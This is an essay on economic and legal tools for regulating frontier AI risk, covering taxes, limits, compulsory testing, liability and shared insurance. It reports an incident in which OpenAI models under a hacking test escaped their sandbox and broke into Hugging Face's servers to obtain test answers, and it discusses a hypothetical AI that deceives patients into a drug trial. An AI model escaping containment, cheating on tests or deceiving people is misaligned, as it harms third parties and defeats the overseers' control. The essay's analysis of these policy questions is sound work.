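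Rivals abroad can also undo the effect of a tax even if no training run moves. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it first. A safe system earns profits, while an unsafe one can cause a catastrophe for which the company pays only part of the damage. A company that releases first has a larger market share later.

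The example below uses their formulas with invented numbers. The market is worth $10 billion in each of two periods if the systems are safe, and a disaster costs $10 billion in liability. There is a 55% chance that the systems are unsafe, and because both companies use similar methods, either both systems are safe or neither is. A company that waits learns from testing whether the systems are safe. A company that releases alone in the first period keeps 80% of the market in the second.

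| What company A does | A's expected profit if B waits | A's expected profit if B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Waits and tests | $2.25 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Releases now | $2.6 billion | $1.75 billion |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Both companies release untested systems and earn $1.75 billion each, when they could have earned $2.25 billion each if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and find it more likely when the first mover gains a bigger advantage and when the companies' systems are more alike. If the two systems' risks were unrelated in this example, each company would wait if it expected the other to wait and release if it expected the other to release. The paper describes the resulting race as driven by "fear of missing out". When testing is unreliable, the companies may instead wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's release.

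A tax of $1 billion on releasing before testing is complete would stop the race in the table. If its rival waits, a company would make $1.6 billion by releasing early, less than the $2.25 billion it would make by waiting too. If its rival releases early, it would make $0.75 billion by doing the same, less than the $0.9 billion it would make by waiting. Unlike a flat tax on compute, this tax makes companies safer, because they use the delay to test.

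If only A's country charges the tax, B still does better by releasing now, so it does. A waits and earns $0.9 billion instead of $1.75 billion. The chance of a disaster stays at 55%, because one unsafe release is enough to create that risk.

Choi and colleagues suggest narrowing the first mover's advantage, for example by supporting open-weight models, and using direct regulation where that isn't enough. Supporting open-weight models fits awkwardly with their assumption that a company can withdraw a system once it turns out to be unsafe. Their model doesn't include governments, but they conclude that international competition makes regulation difficult. They think avoiding a global race may require the United States and China to cooperate, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

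Competing governments would also set their taxes too low. Suppose two countries each have a project worth $50 billion to them, and each project imposes an expected loss of $30 billion on each country. A government that counts only its own citizens sets a tax of $30 billion, and its project goes ahead. With both projects, each country gains $50 billion and loses $60 billion, which leaves it $10 billion worse off than with neither. A tax of $60 billion on each project, covering the harm to both countries, would have stopped both projects.

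Lian and Schaab (2026) examine this type of problem in *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition*. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) say it shows how strategic interactions between countries shape their incentives to regulate. They cite it and work by Choi and colleagues in arguing that international cooperation is essential for AI harms that cross borders.

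A country can limit leakage by taxing AI where companies sell it, whether they trained it at home or abroad. A foreign company would pay the same tax as a domestic one on sales to the same customers. The European Union does something similar for carbon by charging importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel and cement. Like the token tax, a tax on sales would miss models that a company used only internally. It would also miss models that a foreign company sold only in other countries.

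One large market's rules sometimes spread to other countries without any agreement. As ProMarket explains, a company may adopt the strictest standard worldwide because making several versions of a product costs too much. This is called the "Brussels effect", after the European Union's influence. It could help a tiered tax more than a flat one. A company that makes its model safer to earn a lower rate in Europe would probably sell the same model in Brazil. A flat tax on European sales gives the company no reason to change the model.

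Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the rivalry between the United States and China over AI isn't a race, despite what politicians claim, and isn't worth running. Yonathan Arbel also co-wrote the safety credit proposal, which presents safety as America's "decisive advantage" in a competition for AI supremacy. If Arbel and Tokson are right, a country loses less by taxing its developers alone than the table suggests. But the table would still apply to two companies in different countries that want the same customers, even if their governments weren't competing.

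## Does compulsory testing work better than a tax when the risk is disputed?

A tax sets the price of an activity and lets companies decide how much of it to do. A limit sets the amount directly. If officials had perfect information, the two would be equivalent, because anyone who knew the best amount would also know which price would produce it. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which does less damage when the official has to guess. His example is clean air, which costs companies money to provide and benefits everybody else:

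advantage of a tax over a limit = σ² × (C″ + B″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

C″ is how fast the cost of one more unit of clean air rises as companies provide more of it. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each unit is worth less than the one before. The variance σ² measures how far the official may be wrong about companies' costs. If the benefit of one more unit falls faster than its cost rises, the bracket is negative and a limit is better.

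For AI, the training runs a company gives up can take the place of clean air, since each one costs the company some profit and spares the public some harm. Suppose the best number is 20 runs. At that point one more run would earn the company $40 million and do $40 million of harm, and each further run would earn $2 million less than the one before. The official's estimate of the profit per run may be $10 million too high or too low. Under a tax of $40 million a run, the company trains 25 times if the profit is $10 million higher than estimated and 15 times if it is $10 million lower. Under a limit of 20 runs, it trains 20 times in both cases.

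| Harm from each further run | Better instrument | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Always $40 million | Tax | $25 million |
| Rises by $2 million a run | Neither | None |
| Rises by $6 million a run | Limit | $50 million |

When the harm per run is constant, the company should train more if training turns out to be more valuable than expected, and a tax lets it do so. When the harm per run rises steeply, five extra runs earn $225 million but do $275 million of harm.

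Weitzman's examples of steep cases include the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of planes. Relying on a price to attract planes for the rescue would be foolish, because too few might turn up and the result would be disaster. AI could be similar if danger jumps at some level of ability, such as the point where a model can carry out a large cyberattack unaided, but nobody knows where such a jump would come.

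The dispute about AI is mainly over the harm, and uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula. Companies do not respond to that uncertainty under either a tax or a limit, so the two err equally. This changes if profit and harm rise together. If runs that earn $10 million more than expected also do $10 million more harm than expected, the limit is better by $25 million, even when each additional run does as much harm as the last. This may well be true of AI, since a model that is good at finding security flaws is valuable to defenders and attackers alike.

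A tax does better than a limit when many companies with unrelated costs share the activity, because those with the most valuable runs can do more of them. Splitting the runs among three such companies would eliminate the limit's $50 million advantage. But the leading AI developers use similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together, and tradable permits would give a limit most of the same flexibility.

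The choice between a tax and a limit also depends on who makes it. Weitzman (2019) found in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that the original rule still identifies each government's best instrument when pollution crosses borders, provided that the uncertainties are independent. But each government considers only the harm it bears. If the harm rises by $6 million a run, a country that bears a quarter of it sees a rise of $1.5 million, which is less than the $2 million fall in profit. That country would choose a tax even though a limit would be better for the world.

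Weitzman noted in a footnote that officials can't easily measure how much pollution seeps out of an open-pit mine, but they can check whether the owner has installed the required equipment. Similarly, nobody can measure how much risk one AI model adds, but an inspector can check whether its developer has tested it.

### A developer who does not believe the warning

Guerreiro and colleagues study a different reason a tax can fail, which is that the company and the regulator honestly disagree about the harm. In their model, one developer can sell licences for its AI system to identical households in two periods, the short run and the long run. Each licence benefits its buyer and does a little harm to every household, for example by making fraud easier or politics more polarized. The developer charges as much as buyers will pay, so it collects the whole benefit. It also suffers the same harm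 as any one household.

Suppose there are 1,000 households and a licence is worth $10 to its buyer. Society thinks each licence does 2 cents of harm to each household on average, and the developer thinks it does a tenth of a cent.

| For each licence sold | Society's estimate | Developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to one household | $0.02 | $0.001 |
| Harm to all 1,000 households | $20 | $1 |
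| Harm to the developer itself | $0.02 | $0.001 |
| Total harm | $20.02 | $1.001 |
| Benefit to the buyer | $10 | $10 |

A planner who shares society's estimate refuses to release the system, because each licence would lose society $10.02. Without any rules, the developer releases it to everybody, since it counts only its own loss of a tenth of a cent. It would still do so if it accepted society's estimate, because its own loss would then be 2 cents, which is also less than $10. The planner and the developer make different choices whenever the harm to each household is between about 1 cent and $10 a licence.

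Under an ex-post tax, due after the harm, a developer that shared society's estimate would expect to pay $20 a licence and would not release. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this tax leads to the right decisions about testing, release and withdrawal when the developer and society hold the same beliefs. But the developer in the example expects to pay only $1 in tax and, after allowing for its own small loss, to make almost $9 a licence, so it releases. If society is right, the developer owes $20 a licence and loses heavily, but only after the harm has happened.

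The regulator could multiply the tax by 20 so that this developer expects to pay $20. But a second developer might know that its system does half a cent of harm per household. It would expect to pay $100 in tax on a licence that is worth $10 and does about $5 of harm, so it would drop a good product.

An ex-ante tax of $20 a licence, based on society's estimate, stops the harmful release whatever the developer believes, because the developer can't charge more than $10. Strictly, the tax should also correct for the developer's underestimate of its own loss, but that correction is only 1.9 cents here. In this example, the tax fails only when the developer can try the system on a few households first.

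### How many households should try it?

In the model, an early release to some households may reveal how harmful the system is, and a larger group makes this more likely. To continue the example with invented figures, suppose that a test on 100 households always reveals the harm and a test on 25 does so half the time. (The chance is the square root of the group's share of 100.) Society thinks there is a 25% chance that the harm is half a cent, in which case each licence would gain society almost $5, and a 75% chance that it is 2.5 cents, in which case nobody should have the system. Both periods count equally.

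An answer is then worth $1,249 to society on average, and each household in the test costs society $10.02. Adding a 39th household is worth $10.06 because it raises the chance of an answer, but adding a 40th is worth only $9.93. So the planner tests on 39 households, which gives a 62% chance of an answer.

If the developer is 95% sure that the test will go well, it values an answer at about $4,745, almost four times as much as society does, and under the ex-ante tax it tests on all 100 households. To correct for this, the regulator would have to add $2,184 to the tax on 39 licences that sell for $390 in total, solely because the developer is 95% confident instead of 25%. The regulator can't observe that confidence, and the developer would understate it to pay less tax.

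Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system to everyone or only to a limited group. Once the results are in, the regulator approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The limit of 39 depends only on society's estimate. Every developer more optimistic than society wants to sell more than 39, so they all sell exactly 39, and the regulator does not need to know what any of them believes.

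| Rule | Households in the first period | Society's expected gain over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000 | −$20,040 |
| Ex-post tax | 1,000 | −$20,040 to −$8,771 |
| Ban | 0 | $0 |
| Ex-ante tax of expected harm | 100 | $247 |
| Limited test, then approval or withdrawal | 39 | $389 |

The result under an ex-post tax depends on whether the developer changes its mind when the first period goes badly. The two-stage rule performs best, but the ex-ante tax is much closer to it than to the other arrangements and falls short only because the test is too large. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that a second-period tax equal to the full price of a licence works as well as an order to withdraw.

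They also point out that a discontinuous tax can copy the two-stage rule exactly. One version charges nothing if the developer sells exactly 39 licences, and otherwise takes all the developer's revenue plus the revenue it could expect in the second period. Selling a 40th licence would raise the tax bill from zero to $6,725. This tax works like a permit for 39 licences with a heavy fine for breaking it, and the regulator has to work out the number 39 before setting the tax.

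Some harms fall on the users themselves, who may, for example, remember less of what they write when they rely on a chatbot. If they notice this, they pay less for the chatbot, which gives the developer some reason to reduce the harm. If they overlook it, the developer can charge the full price, and the gap between its choice and the best one widens. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the two-stage rule still works in that case and taxes still fall short.

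### What if the regulator is wrong?

Guerreiro and colleagues measure success by society's estimate of the harm, so the regulator in their model is never too cautious. If the developer is right that the harm is a tenth of a cent, releasing the system to everybody in both periods would gain society $17,998. The two-stage rule would gain about $5,970, so its excessive caution would cost about $12,000. The gain is smaller because only 39 households have the system in the first period, and there is a 38% chance that the test is inconclusive, which would keep the system off the market in the second.

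An outsider who did not know whom to believe could weigh that loss against the harm the rule prevents if society is right. The two-stage rule beats an ex-post tax if the chance that society is right exceeds 57%, or 37% if the developer would ignore bad news. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that ex-post taxes do well when developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree. They think the American reliance on lawsuits after the harm suits that situation, and that Europe's bans and compulsory tests suit serious disagreement.

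AI developers know more about their own models than any regulator does, but they have a financial incentive to believe the models are safe. Independent experts disagree too widely to settle the matter. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study of experts' and forecasters' estimates of extreme risks from AI, in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100. The two estimates in the example differ by a factor of 20.

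A regulator can also underestimate the risk. If officials are as optimistic as the developer, they will approve a full release at once and the two-stage rule will have no effect. The rule's value depends on the agency having the expertise to form its own view and enough independence to act on it.

The ranking changes if companies and officials agree about the odds. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing technologies that may each turn out to be harmful, and everyone agrees on the probability. Scientists choose which technology to improve, and people learn about the harm mostly by using the technologies. In this model, a tax equal to the expected harm leads to the best result. But Gans doubts that governments could tax a technology before it has been proven harmful, so he also compares policies that begin only after proof.

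For example, suppose technology A is known to do $15 of harm per use. Technology B has a 40% chance of doing the same harm and otherwise does none, so its expected harm is $6 per use. A use of A is worth $20 to the user, and a use of B is worth $10.

| Value after paying for harm | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | $20 | $10 |
| Tax on proven harm only | $5 | $10 |
| Liability for harm when it happens | $5 | $4 |
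| True value to society | $5 | $4 |

Taxing only A drives users to B, which is worse on average but less well understood. Liability makes users take the risks of both into account, as long as they can afford to pay damages. Gans ranks liability first, then a tax, then a ban on using a harmful technology, and last a ban on research into it. A research ban prevents scientists from improving A enough for its benefits to exceed its harm. In the example, the first version of A was worth $10 a use and did $15 of harm, but the improved version is worth more than the harm it does.

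Liability works here only because users believe B has a 40% chance of being harmful. If they thought it was 1%, they would expect to pay 15 cents and choose B anyway, which is the objection Guerreiro and colleagues raise. Gans accepts that very large harms strengthen the case for bans. If A did $25 of harm, even the improved version would not be worth using. A catastrophe that killed millions would be an extreme example, though its expected harm could still be small if it were unlikely enough.

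### Does waiting teach anything?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue that society should adopt a transformative technology gradually. In their model, people learn over time whether the technology could cause a disaster, even if it is little used, and it may be hard to give up later. Delay therefore gives society a chance to avoid the disaster. They also find that if the harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress can justify slower adoption.

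Suppose a technology would benefit society by $10 billion a year for five years but has a 20% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Releasing it now is worth $30 billion on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether it was dangerous, waiting is worth $32 billion on average, because society would have an 80% chance of getting four years of benefits and would avoid the disaster. If nobody can learn anything without using the technology, waiting a year loses $10 billion of benefits.

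Some AI companies hold the second view. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told Bloomberg Businessweek that the only way to address the risks properly was "to ship product and learn". Gans has argued elsewhere that learning can justify faster adoption if people learn only by using AI and can reverse its adoption. He also acknowledges that when laboratory research can reveal harms, there is more reason to wait for it.

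Laboratory tests reveal more about some AI risks than others. Researchers can find out in a laboratory whether a model can break into a computer network, but they would learn much less there about how elections change when a hundred million people use the same chatbot. A test before release should therefore suit the particular risk, and a delay is most useful if someone does research in the meantime.

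Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which suits fraud or polarization but not catastrophic misuse, where a single user may be enough to cause the catastrophe. A small test is also likely to miss rare users. If one person in a million would try to make a weapon with the AI model, a test on 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of including such a person. Experts who deliberately try to misuse the AI model, a practice called red-teaming, are more likely to find the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues mention red-teaming but leave it out of their economic model for simplicity.

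Their rule also depends on the developer being able to withdraw the system. If a release is permanent, as it is once people have downloaded a model's weights, there is no second stage and the regulator can only allow or forbid the release. In that case a tax equal to the whole price of the licence has the same effect as a ban. A developer could still offer a model through its own servers for a few months before letting anyone download it, and a regulator could require this. The test would show how the model behaves with its safeguards on, but not what people could do after removing them.

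### Limits during development

The two-stage rule applies only once a finished system is ready for customers, so it does not cover dangers that arise in training or inside the company. For example, a limit on licences would not have stopped the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model that earlier stage. A company develops a technology step by step, and nobody can undo a step, just as people who have learned to build a bomb do not forget how. Each step could be an amount of compute used in training. As development continues, the company privately learns whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. So Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case.

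That rule charges a fixed fee for taking part, doesn't tax each step, and sets a hard limit. Because the fee doesn't depend on how far the company goes, the company stops as soon as its own evidence looks bad enough. The company is always keener to continue than the regulator, so the regulator would want to stop at that point too. A tax on each step could make the company stop too early.

The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the company is confident enough to continue but not confident enough to satisfy the regulator. If the government instead charges a steady tax on each step, then in the worst case the company learns nothing for a while, and after that each step without a disaster makes it just confident enough to take the next one. A regulator with the same belief would have stopped long before. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under a wide range of rules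 without a hard limit, there is no bound on how bad the outcome can be. AI developers could easily develop this kind of confidence, since each powerful model that causes no catastrophe makes the next one look safer.

An invented example, using a form of gains and losses from Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper, shows where the limit would fall. The technology has a 90% chance of being beneficial, in which case each unit of development is worth $1 billion to the company and $1 billion to the public. If it is harmful, losses grow faster and faster with development, and the public loses ten times as much as the company.

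| Units of development | Company's loss if harmful | Public's loss if harmful | Who would choose to stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | $9 billion | $90 billion | A regulator who counts only the public |
| 28 | $16 billion | $164 billion | The rule |
| 45 | $90 billion | $900 billion | The company |

The rule sets the limit at the level with the highest combined payoff for the company and the public, given everyone's initial beliefs. The fee is $23.6 billion, the company's entire expected gain from developing up to the limit. If the regulator cares little about revenue, the limit moves back towards 22 units.

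Below the limit, the company decides alone. If new evidence cut the chance of a benefit to 80%, the regulator would want to stop at 14 units, but the company would continue to 28. Koh and Sanguanmoo guarantee only that the average result will be no worse than if the company had learned nothing. The rule also depends on the regulator's starting belief, as the two-stage rule does. If the chance of a benefit were really 50%, a limit of 28 would be much too high.

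Koh and Sanguanmoo find that when the regulator is also learning, it should raise or lower the limit only as its own view of the danger changes. A company therefore could not get a higher limit by announcing that its private tests were reassuring. This gives governments a strong reason to employ people who can run tests themselves.

### Sandboxes and restricted releases

Both models resemble existing regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a new product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced sandboxes for financial technology in 2015, and regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of them by 2020. American and German authorities run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes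 for AI.

In most sandboxes, unlike in the models, companies choose whether to apply. A company that expects to do badly in a test can stay out and, unless another rule stops it, release its product as usual. The two-stage rule works only if the test is compulsory for every system that society considers risky.

A few AI companies have limited their own releases. Guerreiro and colleagues describe Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, as a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model to gather information about the risks before wider deployment. They write that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would do this on purpose.

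Their own model also makes it rather surprising. In it, a developer tests voluntarily only if its expected loss from the harm exceeds the price it could charge. In the example the loss is a tenth of a cent and the price is $10, so the developer would test only if it expected a loss more than 10,000 times larger. Anthropic presumably had other reasons to be careful, such as pressure from customers, employees and the law.

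A voluntary test still differs from the two-stage rule because the developer decides how many people take part and judges the results. Under the model, an optimistic developer would include too many people. Like the regulator, it would withdraw a system that looked disastrous, since a disaster would harm the company too, and release one that looked harmless. The two would disagree about systems that are profitable for the company and bad for everyone else. Project Glasswing shows that a limited release is practical, but it gives little evidence of what a company would do if a test revealed such a system.

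OpenAI's forced split of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers came a little closer to the rule because it resembled a compulsory first stage. The second stage would also need a regulator to say in advance which results would lead to approval and which to withdrawal.

Compulsory testing, like the tax on untested releases described earlier, stops companies from winning customers by skipping the test. But a developer that believed its system was safe and expected a large lead might pay the tax and release without testing. To set a high enough tax, the regulator would have to guess how much that lead was worth to each company, which it wouldn't need to do if it prohibited untested releases.

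## Can courts, insurers or investors put a price on the risk?

To set a tax, a cap or a compulsory test, an official must estimate the danger before anything has gone wrong. Several proposals give that job to somebody else. A jury could set the price after an accident. Rival companies could watch one another if each had to help pay for the others' disasters. Insurers and investors could charge for taking on the risk, and would lose their own money if they charged too little. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, would base the price on an outcome that everyone can observe afterwards.

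### Damages as a price

Damages work like a tax paid after the harm, so in principle they should make a company as careful as a tax paid in advance would. American law usually doesn't achieve this because the victim has to prove that the company was negligent. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who hits someone with a large SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether he needed such a big car. Similarly, a developer that runs the standard safety tests will probably owe nothing if someone gets around the safeguards and uses the model for a huge scam.

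Suppose a model earns $30 million and does $50 million of harm on average, even with every standard precaution. Under the negligence rule, the developer owes nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, the developer expects to lose $20 million and doesn't release it. US courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Weil wants them to treat frontier AI development the same way, because much of the danger remains even when developers take reasonable care.

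Weil thinks the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the test answers. *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* explains that if a human employee had done this to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired and trained the employee carefully. But the law doesn't treat an AI system as an employee or a person, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's staff were negligent. That could be hard, since OpenAI had instructed and trained its models not to behave this way and had tried to isolate the test. Some security researchers blame OpenAI for failing to set up the test environment properly, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing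 OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

Lawmakers are starting to close this gap. A California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make developers liable, however careful they were, when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it. This would apply only if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model was at fault.

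The Hugging Face case hasn't yet produced a price for the risk. By late July, the company had not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences and a full record of what the agents did, but OpenAI had agreed to neither. In September, the legal group LASST sued OpenAI, arguing that its "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" is an unfair business practice (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued, and a group of nonprofits asked a court to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

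These suits mainly ask judges to order companies to change what they do, which makes them closer to a limit than to a tax. California also wants money, including civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, as Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Bonta counts 80 known incidents, which would bring $200,000 in penalties if each were one violation. If a court instead counted each of the 17,000 or so actions that Hugging Face recorded during the break-in, the total would be about $42 million. Neither figure depends on how close the agents came to doing something worse. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up the profits from its risky practices. Those profits may be far more or far less than the risk the company imposed.

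### More than a company can pay

Even strict liability stops working once damages exceed what a company owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The table shows what a developer worth $1 trillion would pay if it owed $10 million for each death.

| Deaths | Damages | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
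| Everyone in the United States | $3.4 quadrillion | $1 trillion at most, if any court is left to order it |

Suppose this developer could limit a disaster to 200,000 deaths instead of a million. If the disaster happened, the public would save $8 trillion, but the developer would save nothing because it would go bankrupt either way. The developer would, however, gain from a safeguard that made the disaster less likely. Cutting the probability from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 would save the public $500 million on average and the developer $50 million, so the developer would pay for the safeguard only if it cost less than $50 million. The gap between the public's savings and the developer's would be larger for a smaller company. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe expects to owe little, a problem that testing rules are meant to address.

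Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance so that victims could collect more than the company is worth. He would apply the requirement even to models used only internally, since the Hugging Face break-in came from an internal test. But he accepts that some risks, which he calls uninsurable, are too large for any insurer, and that nobody could make a claim after an extinction.

### Paying for near misses

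Weil proposes charging companies for uninsurable risk when a smaller accident reveals it. An ordinary award compensates victims for the harm they suffered. Weil would add punitive damages, which US courts can already award for very bad conduct, and set them equal to the catastrophic harm the company had risked.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't find enough willing patients, so it deceives people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. Nobody told the system to lie. It revealed that its goals differed from its makers' in a way that hurt a few people, whereas a more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage. If building and using the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the company would owe a millionth of the value of humanity, divided among everyone with a related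 claim. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

extra damages = uninsurable risk × (plaintiff's harm ÷ all harm that courts can compensate) × (plaintiff's elasticity ÷ average elasticity)

The elasticity measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of extinction, the elasticity is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

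Suppose the trial system harmed patients by deceiving them and also overcharged hospitals because of a billing error. If the system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American, the extra damages would total $3.4 billion.

| Plaintiffs | Harm suffered | Elasticity | Extra damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived patients | $20 million | 1 | $1.7 billion |
| Overcharged hospitals | $80 million | 0.25 | $1.7 billion |

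The patients suffered a fifth of the harm but receive half of the money, because a system that deceives people is more alarming than one that adds up bills wrongly. The average elasticity, weighted by each group's harm, is 0.4. The formula rewards reducing the catastrophic risk, so if the company halved the billing errors and changed nothing else, it would owe less in ordinary damages but still owe $3.4 billion in extra damages.

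### The number a jury would have to guess

If Hugging Face were the only victim in its case, it would have suffered all of the harm, and its elasticity would be the average. Both fractions in the formula would then equal one, and the extra damages would equal the uninsurable risk that OpenAI's test had created. The table gives the award for several possible risks of killing every American.

| Risk created by the test | Extra damages |
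|---|---|
| One in a billion | $3.4 million |
| One in 34 million | $100 million |
| One in a million | $3.4 billion |
| One in 10,000 | $340 billion |

Delangue's request for $100 million of computing power happens to match the second row, though he was thinking of cyber defences. Weil says the uninsurable risk here may have been small, because all the evidence suggests that the models were pursuing only the test answers. But he adds that once OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and the models had escaped, only the narrowness of that goal prevented something worse.

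The jury would therefore have to estimate the same probability that a tax official can't calculate, but it would have some advantages. Lawyers for both sides could question experts, the court could make the company hand over documents, and an estimate would be needed only for models that had caused harm. Weil suggests that model evaluators break the risk into steps, much as reactor engineers do. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would if it were capable. The total across all the ways they identified would be a lower bound, since they might miss some.

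Weil adds that the jury should estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the company decided to train or use the system. The accident shouldn't change the estimate, because the company didn't know about it then. The accident is evidence that the system was dangerous all along, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, since the company will probably withdraw it. Weil accepts that several estimates may be reasonable and would let the jury choose among them. If the reasonable range ran from one in a million to one in 10,000, one jury could award $3.4 billion and another $340 billion on the same evidence.

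The formula also depends on how likely the accident was. Suppose a system that carries $3.4 billion of uninsurable risk had a one-in-ten chance of causing a $100 million accident. The company pays nothing if no accident happens, so its damages after an accident must be $34 billion for it to pay the right amount on average. Weil's formula produces this sum if "all harm" means the harm expected beforehand, which is $10 million. But he also suggests that the jury could use the harm that occurred. The company would then owe $3.4 billion one time in ten, and its expected bill would be a tenth of the risk it had created.

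Weil's proposal also needs small accidents, or "warning shots", to be much more common than catastrophes. He writes that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a loss up to 1,000 times as large as the maximum insurable one. With only ten, they probably won't be enough to prevent the most extreme risks. Suppose a company can pay at most $1 trillion and each death counts as a $10 million loss. Damages could then cover a disaster with a million deaths if there were ten warning shots per catastrophe, but covering the death of every American would take 3,400. Nobody knows the real ratio, and Weil says that if warning shots turn out to be rare, governments may have to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs.

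A company might also eliminate the warning shots without reducing the risk. It could train its system never to do anything that would give a small number of people grounds to sue, without changing what the system would do if it had a chance to seize something important. Weil has conceded that liability could give companies strong incentives to do this. He would allow the extra damages only if the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one, but a jury may not be able to tell whether they would. Companies would also have more reason to hide accidents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified itself five days later. OpenAI might have hesitated if the admission had cost it billions.

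American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful. If cleaning up after the break-in cost Hugging Face $10 million, punitive damages could hardly exceed $90 million, which corresponds to a risk of about one in 38 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people who aren't part of the lawsuit, but Weil's damages are meant to account for the risk to everyone.

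Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments write proper regulations. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because liability deals directly with the risks developers impose on others. His argument is persuasive for harms of up to perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, where strict liability would make developers weigh the cost of an activity they understand better than any regulator does. For extinction, the gap-filler view seems stronger, because a court would need a risk estimate that nobody has and the power to award damages that courts have so far forbidden.

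### Sharing the bill among rivals

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't cover the damages, all the other frontier companies would have to pay the rest. Similarly, when a US insurer fails, a state guaranty association charges the surviving insurers to pay claims from the failed company's customers.

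Each company's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating that risk from figures such as compute, number of parameters and AI revenue, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits uses a formula to set what it charges banks.

For example, suppose company D is worth $100 billion and causes a $1 trillion disaster. D loses everything, and the other three companies split the bill for the remaining $900 billion.

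| Company | Share of the remaining bill | Payment | Value of halving a one-in-1,000 risk at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $450 billion | $225 million |
| B | 30% | $270 billion | $135 million |
| C | 20% | $180 billion | $90 million |

The last column shows why Friedman expects the companies to monitor one another. Company A would gain $225 million on average if it could halve the risk at D, so it would be willing to send engineers to D or give away a safety tool that it would otherwise keep to itself. He thinks companies might also agree on shared safety practices and outside audits, and that these agreements should be exempt from antitrust law. They could also insure one another through a mutual insurer that they own, as many large American law firms do, with better coverage for members that meet higher safety standards.

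The American nuclear industry offers some evidence that this can work. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates every plant. But the owners probably worried less about the shared bill than about another accident turning the public against every reactor in the country. AI companies might respond to the same fear without a new law.

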